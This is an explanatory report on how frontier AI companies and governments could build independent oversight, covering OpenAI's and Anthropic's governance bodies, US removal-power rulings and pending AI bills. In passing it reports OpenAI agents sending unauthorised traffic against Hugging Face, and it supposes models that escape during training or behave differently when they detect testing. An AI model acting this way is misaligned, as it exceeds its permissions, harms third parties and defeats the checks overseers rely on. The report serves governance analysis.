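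The members have a stake in the idea because the board wants to advise AI companies itself. Some of those companies have privately shown interest, but Meta has so far declined to let the board work with them, according to AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. The refusal illustrates how much control a company can keep over a board it set up, even when it cannot dismiss the members.

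The Oversight Board's funding and protection against dismissal would transfer well to AI, but its method of review would need more work. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, whereas a developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. A panel can also judge a post by reading it, while judging a model would require engineers, computing power and perhaps weeks of tests.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

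OpenAI's management briefs the company's Safety and Security Committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee can delay a release until OpenAI deals with its concerns. The directors set up the committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other three members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

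State officials gave this power firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

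- The committee belongs to the foundation, not to the company.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' profits.
- Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see its information on safety.

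The conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly, since two outside officials could object. But the committee is only slightly separate from the business. When the new structure began, the three members other than Kolter sat on both boards. If a halt takes a majority of the four, he needs the votes of two people who also oversee the company's commercial success.

The committee is not publicly known to have delayed a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has forced changes in private or has never disagreed with management.

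A power over releases would also have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, which began in internal training and evaluations.

### Dismissed staff write to the committee

OpenAI's safety committee is made up of part-time directors, who depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong. In October 2026, three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and to two other OpenAI bodies with safety duties, a week after OpenAI fired them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

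The three denied leaking to the press. They argued that they had acted within the company's norms while it was still writing the rules for such an investigation. They urged OpenAI to keep Altman's September 2026 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and to explain clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

The letter presents only their side of a disputed dismissal. But even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases, an engineer who has just seen colleagues dismissed may hesitate before calling a director. The 2025 conditions give Kolter a seat outside the company's board and access to its safety information, but they cannot ensure that he hears about problems. A committee like his would be stronger if employees could report to it confidentially and if management had to consult it before dismissing safety staff.

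### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust influences the company through a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The directors can in turn replace the chief executive. The trust does not review models or approve releases. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company designed the arrangement to keep them free of any financial interest in its success.

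The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A pseudonymous writer called loops reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that by October 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust filled four of them.

One of those four seats was empty at the time. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan to the other three. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, and holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. Without a fourth director, the trust's appointees did not have a majority. If they had voted against the other three directors, Amodei, whom the trust was supposed to check, would have broken the tie.

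Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They can bring in expertise without asking the company's shareholders, as when Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, predicted that the company's coming IPO would put growing pressure on the whole structure. In an earlier announcement of a new trustee, Anthropic named Neil Buddy Shah as the trust's chair and said the trust also advises the company's leadership on AI's benefits and risks.

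A one-year term is short for someone who may have to oppose a powerful company. A trustee who annoys her colleagues could lose her seat within months, and they would not need to give a reason. How anyone could remove her sooner is less clear, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops wrote. Yoshino and Lemos criticise both the short terms and the secrecy, but call the trust innovative.

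Shareholders can change the arrangement in two ways. They can convert the Class T shares into ordinary ones, but loops found that this needs the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. They can also alter the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described when it announced the trust in 2023. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power.

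### The founders' share after flotation

Anthropic's securities filing of 26 October 2026 for its stock market flotation set out five classes of common stock, with only one for sale to the public, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A single share gives the seven co-founders together a majority, 50.1 percent, of the votes on general shareholder matters, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

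Anthropic's trust still elects four of the company's seven directors and can also stop company decisions, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Swiss business magazine Bilanz. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left.

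This protects Anthropic well against investors who would put faster profits ahead of safety, because those investors cannot outvote the founders, but it offers less protection against the founders themselves. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei for releasing a dangerous model, he and the other founders could ask employees to help overrule the trust. Many employees own shares and could lose a lot of money if the release were halted.

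Employees can influence who controls an AI company. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had voted him out then left the board. Employees could also restrain Anthropic's founders by refusing to side with them against the trust.

Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees would start such a fight over safety, because he sees the trust as a good governance body, not a safety body. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says the filing leaves the company some leeway in its promise to put humanity's benefit first.

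### Twelve companies' safety frameworks

Most AI companies promise far less independent oversight than these three structures might suggest. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with reasons and quotations from the framework.

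Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. The median was 20 percent for governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, oversight by the board of directors, risk culture and transparency. A company that matched the highest score on each governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, so companies could have made much stronger promises by copying one another.

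The scores for individual checks were often zero:

- **A dedicated executive risk officer:** the median was 0 percent. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 percent each.
- **Internal audit:** seven of the twelve companies scored 0 percent.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that independent oversight mechanisms are largely absent. In many frameworks, it is also unclear who makes the final decision to pause development or who can veto it. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why, much as Meta changed the policies that its Oversight Board applies.

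The study acknowledges that it scored what companies wrote down rather than what they did, and that it checked only whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. A company with a strict safety committee would therefore score badly if its framework barely mentioned the committee, while one with a timid committee could score well if its framework included an impressive chart. The companies may also have revised their frameworks since December 2025.

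The written promises still matter, because laws have begun to rely on them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. But a court would struggle to find that a company had broken a promise to "consider" a pause, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their wording vague.

### An outside body to judge companies' answers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small independent body to test such promises. It would ask each company who inside can say no to a decision, who outside checks it, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. An acceptable answer would need a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a tested or previously used power to stop the system. A company that had never tested this power could meet the last requirement by admitting that.

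If a company replied that its "leadership team takes safety decisions very seriously", the body would publish this as a non-answer. It would accept a reply with the name of the officer who can stop a training run, the date she received that power, the number of decisions she had changed and a description of her last test of the stop procedure. The body would not inspect models, certify their safety or issue ratings.

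The body would have five to seven members, drawn from AI safety research, institutional investment, law or supervision, an industry that uses AI, and public health or another field with mature accountability rules. The companies and funds it judges could not have seats. The members would choose their own chair, and the proposal gives the chair no special powers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat independence as a matter of who can remove members and who pays them. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Their pay would come from a pool funded by AI companies and large investors. No contributor could supply more than 20 percent, so the body would need at least five contributors and would lose no more than a fifth of its income if one left. It would also need two years of funding before it published its first judgement. American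 proposals for an industry-funded standards body would also have to specify who pays.

The two questions are a good quick test for finding the weak points of the existing bodies. At Meta's board, trustees chosen by the company can remove members, and the company decides on future funding. The proposal also has gaps. It does not specify who appoints the first members, and it sets no grounds for removal, so on a body of five, three members could dismiss a fourth because they disliked her dissents. The Oversight Board protects its members better here because it allows removal only for misconduct.

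The limited task could also grow. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend placing supervisors inside AI companies with the authority to stop large training runs, risky releases and the use of agents outside test environments. The independent body would administer the supervisors' pay and receive their unresolved concerns, and later, only it could extend an emergency stop. Five people who read companies' answers twice a year would then have close to a regulator's power, and they would need far more staff, money and legal protection than the proposal provides.

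Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions and could benefit if companies adopted its ideas. The paper also proposes that the body dissolve if no company or fund takes part within two years, which would at least prevent it from remaining as an empty reassurance.

### Access, speed and confidentiality

Companies have good arguments for keeping oversight close to the people who build the models. An insider can read the training logs, question the engineers and stop a run the same day, while the Oversight Board's ordinary procedure could take half a year. Internal bodies can also discuss a model's weaknesses without revealing them to attackers, and a company may be more candid with people who cannot leak its trade secrets to a rival.

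Even people with access may not recognise a danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Speed helps only if the person who recognises the danger can act or quickly reach someone who can.

Confidentiality also prevents a committee from showing that it would stop a release, because it never reveals whether it has done so. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing the existence and outcome of each important decision while the supervisor keeps the evidence. OpenAI's committee could do this by reporting each year how many releases it had reviewed, delayed and changed. An attacker would learn almost nothing from those figures.

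The objection that the founder can rewrite the rules is harder to answer when the founder is a company. A company can promise not to interfere, but it can usually amend the promise, cut the body's funding or change the policy that the body enforces. Meta made its past payments irrevocable but kept control of future funding and the content rules. Anthropic gave a trust most of the board seats, but the company's founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

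OpenAI's 2025 arrangement comes closest to an answer because state officials can enforce it. An attorney general can sue over a broken commitment, which neither Kolter nor a trustee can easily do against colleagues. A company could keep its reviewers inside, where they can see the models and act quickly, and give an outside authority the right to veto any change to the reviewers' powers, budget or membership. That authority would also need to know when the reviewers had objected, or it might defend a committee's rules for years without learning that management was ignoring the committee.

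## The United States: a dismissed review board and the 2026 proposals for a regulator

In 2022 the US government set up an expert board to investigate major hacking incidents. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Congress is now considering bills that would let a federal regulator block frontier AI models. A president could not abolish such a regulator alone, but since June 2026 Congress has had much less power to protect its leaders from dismissal.

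### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022. The White House modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Its members were officials from security and law enforcement agencies and experts from private companies. They could advise the secretary of homeland security and the president directly, according to Security Magazine's *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* (2025).

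Biden's order gave the secretary most of the control over the board. Every two years the secretary named a chair and a deputy chair, one from government and one from the private sector. The first chair was Robert Silvers, a DHS under secretary, and his deputy was Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google. Silvers worked for the secretary in his main job, so he did not serve in a personal capacity.

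Under the order, the chair and deputy chair could not open an investigation. The secretary convened the board after a serious incident, or whenever the secretary or the president wanted a review. The order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, a Russian spying operation, but its first review covered a software flaw called Log4Shell. Later reviews covered the hacking group Lapsus$ and a break-in at Microsoft, as Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* recounts.

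The Microsoft review was the board's best-known work. In 2023 hackers linked to China read email accounts at 22 organisations, including the commerce secretary's account. Adkins stepped aside from the review because Google competes with Microsoft, and Dmitri Alperovitch, another private member, became acting deputy chair. In April 2024 the board reported that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate explanation of the break-in on its website for months and corrected it only after the board asked about it repeatedly.

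The board achieved this without the power to compel evidence. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, and a company with more to hide might have refused. In 2023 DHS asked Congress to write the board into law and give it a limited power to issue subpoenas, but Congress did not.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. In a memo, he justified this as necessary to stop the "misuse of resources", according to DHInsights' *Trump axes key cyber defense group amid Chinese hacking investigation* (2025). The department told the outgoing members they could reapply. One well-known member, Chris Krebs, had resigned on 18 January (InformationWeek's *Trump Fires Cyber Safety Board Investigating Salt Typhoon Hackers* (2025)).

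The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into nine large telecommunications companies. Kowatek's *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs* quotes Representative Bennie Thompson, a Democrat, who feared that the president wanted to fill the board with loyalists and that this would delay the inquiry.

The dismissals stopped the investigation, but they covered every DHS advisory committee, so they do not show that anyone wanted to stop this one in particular. A dismissed member told Axios that the review was at an early stage (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board in 2024, expected any new members to start almost from scratch, with little more than interview notes. The board had also needed a few years to learn how to run an investigation,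 and it lost that experience along with its members.

*DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), by someone with experience of two other DHS committees, describes the mass dismissal as a clear break with past practice and predicts that new committees will tell the department what it wants to hear. Only past practice had protected the members, because Biden's order listed no grounds for removing anyone and required no hearing. The board also depended on DHS for staff and money, and the secretary decided every two years whether to renew it.

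Huffman ended the memberships but did not formally abolish the board, which does not appear to have published a review since. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* describes it as disbanded.

A law would have given the review board more protection, but perhaps not enough. Congress had created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights, yet Trump fired its Democratic members in the same weeks. That left one member and no quorum. Brookings points out that the remaining member or the staff could still issue a report on a surveillance project the board had already opened, but the board itself could not. A quorum rule normally prevents a few members from speaking for the whole board, but here it let a president stop the board from issuing reports without dismissing all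 its members.

### From the First Congress to Humphrey's Executor

The US Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials but mentions their removal only in connection with impeachment. The First Congress debated this gap in 1789. James Madison and others argued that the president may dismiss executive officers at will, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* explains. In 1926 the Supreme Court endorsed this view in *Myers v. United States*, a case about a dismissed postmaster.

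Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had cited none of these. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court upheld the restriction because it considered the commission's work more like a court's or a legislature's than the executive's.

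For the next 91 years Congress could therefore build an independent regulator to a standard design: several experts with staggered terms, each removable only for cause (Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026)). Senators still had this tradition in mind in 2023, when Senator Blumenthal's office published a framework under which developers of sophisticated AI models would have registered with an independent oversight body. The body would have licensed developers and audited companies that applied for licenses.

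### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Slaughter's dismissal letter said her service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities" and did not accuse her of misconduct. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* recounts that she sued and that a federal district court, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, ordered the government to reinstate her.

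The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her on 29 June 2026 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* calls the decision one of the most consequential in administrative law in nearly a century. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes it as a major expansion of the president's control over bodies that once served as a check on him.

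In a companion case, the Court did not let Trump fire a Federal Reserve official, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. An AI regulator would have little claim to the same treatment, because the justices had earlier described the central bank as a uniquely structured, quasi-private institution with roots in the first national banks.

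A regulator that licensed models, fined companies or ordered them to halt a training run would almost certainly exercise executive power. Suppose Congress created a commission of five AI experts with staggered five-year terms, one ending each year. Under the old law, a new president could not have appointed a majority until the third year. Now the president could dismiss all five on the first day and, if the law allowed temporary appointments, replace them immediately.

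Congress may still be able to limit the president's power to remove members of a board that only investigates and advises, because such a board arguably exercises no executive power. Another option is to copy the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. An AI review board structured this way could publish a damning report on a company without the president being able to fire its members, but it would have no power to block the company's models.

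Under American law, therefore, members of a review board can be protected from removal only if the board's power is limited to issuing warnings, because the president can dismiss at will an official who can order a halt.

Congress could try to make dismissals slower and more public by requiring notice and written reasons. Its experience with inspectors general, who look for waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, is discouraging. A president must by law give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, but Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. José Bustani also won his case against the OPCW without returning to his post.

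### Three bills in Congress

The three main proposals for regulating frontier AI all put the regulator inside the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December 2026.

The oldest proposal began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June. The draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, describes it as a measure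 to make AI development visible, with "a big stick attached".

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains how the July version would work. An under secretary of commerce would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check the largest developers. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents. A violation could cost $1 million a day. The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could enforce the penalties.

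The FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, even if the company used it only internally. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for giving little attention to the office that would do the work. A future secretary could easily shrink or reorganise an office whose structure Congress had left open. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that whistleblowers would have had no way to report violations. ARI also opposed the bill's limits on state laws.

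Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two rivals that appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer wrote the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills in their current form.

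| Bill | Who tests models | How the government can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | It can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards. |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | It can withhold approval. |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. |

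The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before internal use and before release, and the model would have to meet government standards. The department's AI centre could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face.

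### How fast a secretary could act

One official can act within hours, and all three bills would use that speed. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a targeted power over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

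Most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Until then, the secretary could halt a model but would lack many of the evaluators and standards for judging whether it was dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

The three bills also differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release an advanced model until it had approval, so an overworked or hesitant official would delay the release. Under an emergency power, the model stays in use unless the secretary acts. Approval is the safer rule for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but it would make every release depend on an official whom the president can replace. A president could use that power to delay a model from a company that had criticised him, or to speed up approval of a model made by a supporter.

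Judging by the descriptions from Hashim and colleagues and from the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, none of the bills leaves the emergency decision to a group of experts. The president appoints the commerce secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss her at any time. Under secretaries normally hold office on the same terms. The president could therefore dismiss a secretary who halted an influential company's most profitable model, and her successor could lift the order.

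One good argument for this chain of command is that voters can hold a president responsible for a reckless release or a needless ban, while few could name a member of an expert commission. Another is that a president can remove a secretary who ignores a danger. But the commerce secretary must also promote American business, and every halt would conflict with that duty.

### A halt and a refusal to halt

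A company could normally challenge a halt in court, but nobody could easily challenge a secretary's decision not to halt a dangerous model. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets judges set aside arbitrary federal agency decisions, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise due process. But in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

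If government evaluators advise a halt and the secretary declines, the developer has no reason to sue, and the public may never learn about the advice. A bill could reduce this risk by requiring the secretary to answer the advice in writing within a few days and to send both the advice and the answer to Congress. The advice could come from an expert board with no power to halt anything, and that lack of power might also let Congress protect the board's members from dismissal.

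State attorneys general offer another safeguard because the president cannot dismiss them. The July FRONTIER Act would have let those who opted in read confidential reports and sue. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) gave this as a reason why the federal government would not be a "single point of failure". None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. However, a state lawsuit takes months, and only the federal government would hold the emergency power.

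### The White House and the Commerce Department's centre

The bills would give more work to the Commerce Department's AI centre, whose independence is already in doubt. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by PBS News in November, cites sources who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

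An informal line of reporting can influence staff before they write anything down, for instance if a White House official asks whether the summary really needs to include a worrying result, though it does not prove that anyone changed a test result. A rule against dismissal would not prevent such influence, and neither would judicial review, because there would be no decision to review.

The administration already has its own system. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. A White House body called the SI Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think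 the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

A statute would be harder to undo than an executive order, which lasts only as long as a president wants it. The Cyber Safety Review Board was created under an executive order, and its members were dismissed. A later president could weaken a statute by appointing an official who rarely used its powers, but only Congress could repeal it.

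### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator in July 2026. His Frontier AI Standards Body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by American brokers, that regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the treasury secretary's involvement.

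The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three specialists including two former government advisers on AI, analyses the plan. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

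Like OpenAI's safety committee, such a body would focus on releases, so it could miss a model that escaped during training. The 30 days may also be too short to evaluate a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

A private body has a clear advantage after *Trump v. Slaughter* because its experts would not be federal officers, so the president could not simply dismiss them. But the SEC's commissioners would supervise them, and the ruling presumably lets the president replace those commissioners at will. A president who disliked a finding could then put pressure on the body through the SEC.

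Private status could also slow an AI standards body down. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm through an expedited procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not use that power without a government agency's prior review. An AI standards body that wanted to halt a model overnight might face the same objection. Congress could avoid the problem by letting the body recommend a halt and a federal official order it, but the decision would then again rest with someone the president can dismiss.

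The Council's specialists accept that the FINRA model could work, but they warn that its designers have left open how to pay for it and whether companies must grant access to their models. Outside evaluators now see models only when a company agrees, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. The new regulator would also hold secrets that no financial regulator has, and foreign spies would try to steal them. If it depended too much on intelligence agencies for protection, it could become one of their branches.

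### Licensed private regulators

Several private regulators could share the work that Hassabis would give to a single private body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private regulators that compete with one another. AI companies could choose whether to join one. Those that joined would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models.

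Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which methods of oversight work best. Competition among private regulators would test several at once. He would also regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly. A private regulator could then examine a company's finished products and also its internal research, which Hassabis's pre-release tests would not cover.

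Whether a company joined would depend largely on how much the legal protection was worth. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a successful lawsuit over misuse, *L* the damages, and *c* the yearly cost of oversight. A company that cared only about money would join if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

A company facing a 1 percent annual chance of $5 billion in damages would pay up to $50 million a year for oversight. But a lawsuit cannot recover more than the company has, and a catastrophe could cause far more damage than that. The incentive to pay for oversight would be too small for the disasters Ball most wants to prevent. The liability protection would also leave some victims without compensation from the company, so the oversight would need to prevent enough harm to justify their loss.

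The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is compatible with Ball's in principle. He would shield companies when a customer misuses a model, while the bill would hold them responsible for what a model does unprompted.

If a multi-member commission granted the licences, the president could dismiss its members under *Trump v. Slaughter*. The private regulators' staff would be safer from dismissal, and five separate organisations would be harder to intimidate than one office. But a commission with new members could threaten to withdraw a strict regulator's licence, or license a lenient competitor.

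Companies could also cause this leniency by looking for the easiest regulator. There are already suspicions that researchers do this with American research ethics boards that charge fees. If each of five licensed regulators independently had a 30 percent chance of passing a particular unsafe model, a developer that could try them all until one approved would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A rule that every regulator must see earlier rejections would also help, as would random assignment, which Meta's Oversight Board uses for its panels.

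### Capture, expertise and pay

Critics of these plans worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Council's specialists compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent capture by having more public governors than industry ones. But public governors can develop conflicts of interest, and the board's priorities may then drift even though public governors are still the majority.

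The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI already rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from evaluators they have chosen. In September a coalition of organisations asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory (ARI, 2026).

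Companies also try to shape the law, and one that sincerely wants regulation may still prefer a version that suits its business. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder.

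Defenders of industry-funded bodies reply that the people who best understand frontier models work in the industry and that a government office cannot hire enough of them. Trahan's office argued in June that private verification bodies are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same methods as the companies they check. The Council's specialists agree that skilled evaluators are the scarcest resource. Most federal employees earn no more than about $200,000 a year, far less than an AI company may offer an experienced researcher.

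The argument about pay is weaker than it looks, because Congress can set higher salaries. It has let the SEC and several banking regulators pay more than the ordinary federal scale so that they can compete with Wall Street for staff. It could do the same for an AI regulator and fund the agency through a compulsory fee on developers. Developers would still supply the money, but they could not withhold it after an unwelcome decision.

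An evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI next year may go easy on it now, whoever pays her salary. A two-year ban on taking such jobs would reduce the temptation but also discourage some good candidates from applying. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would face a subtler pressure to be lenient, because they would work every day beside the engineers they were judging. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each may stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate between companies in the same way, if the companies accepted the risk that an evaluator might carry knowledge of their methods to a competitor.

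The Council's specialists would have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use, but none of the companies' money would go towards deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would be a neutral body that handled funding and accreditation between developers and evaluators. Under either plan, a company could still employ most of the world's experts on its own model, but it would not choose who tested that model or write the standard it had to meet.
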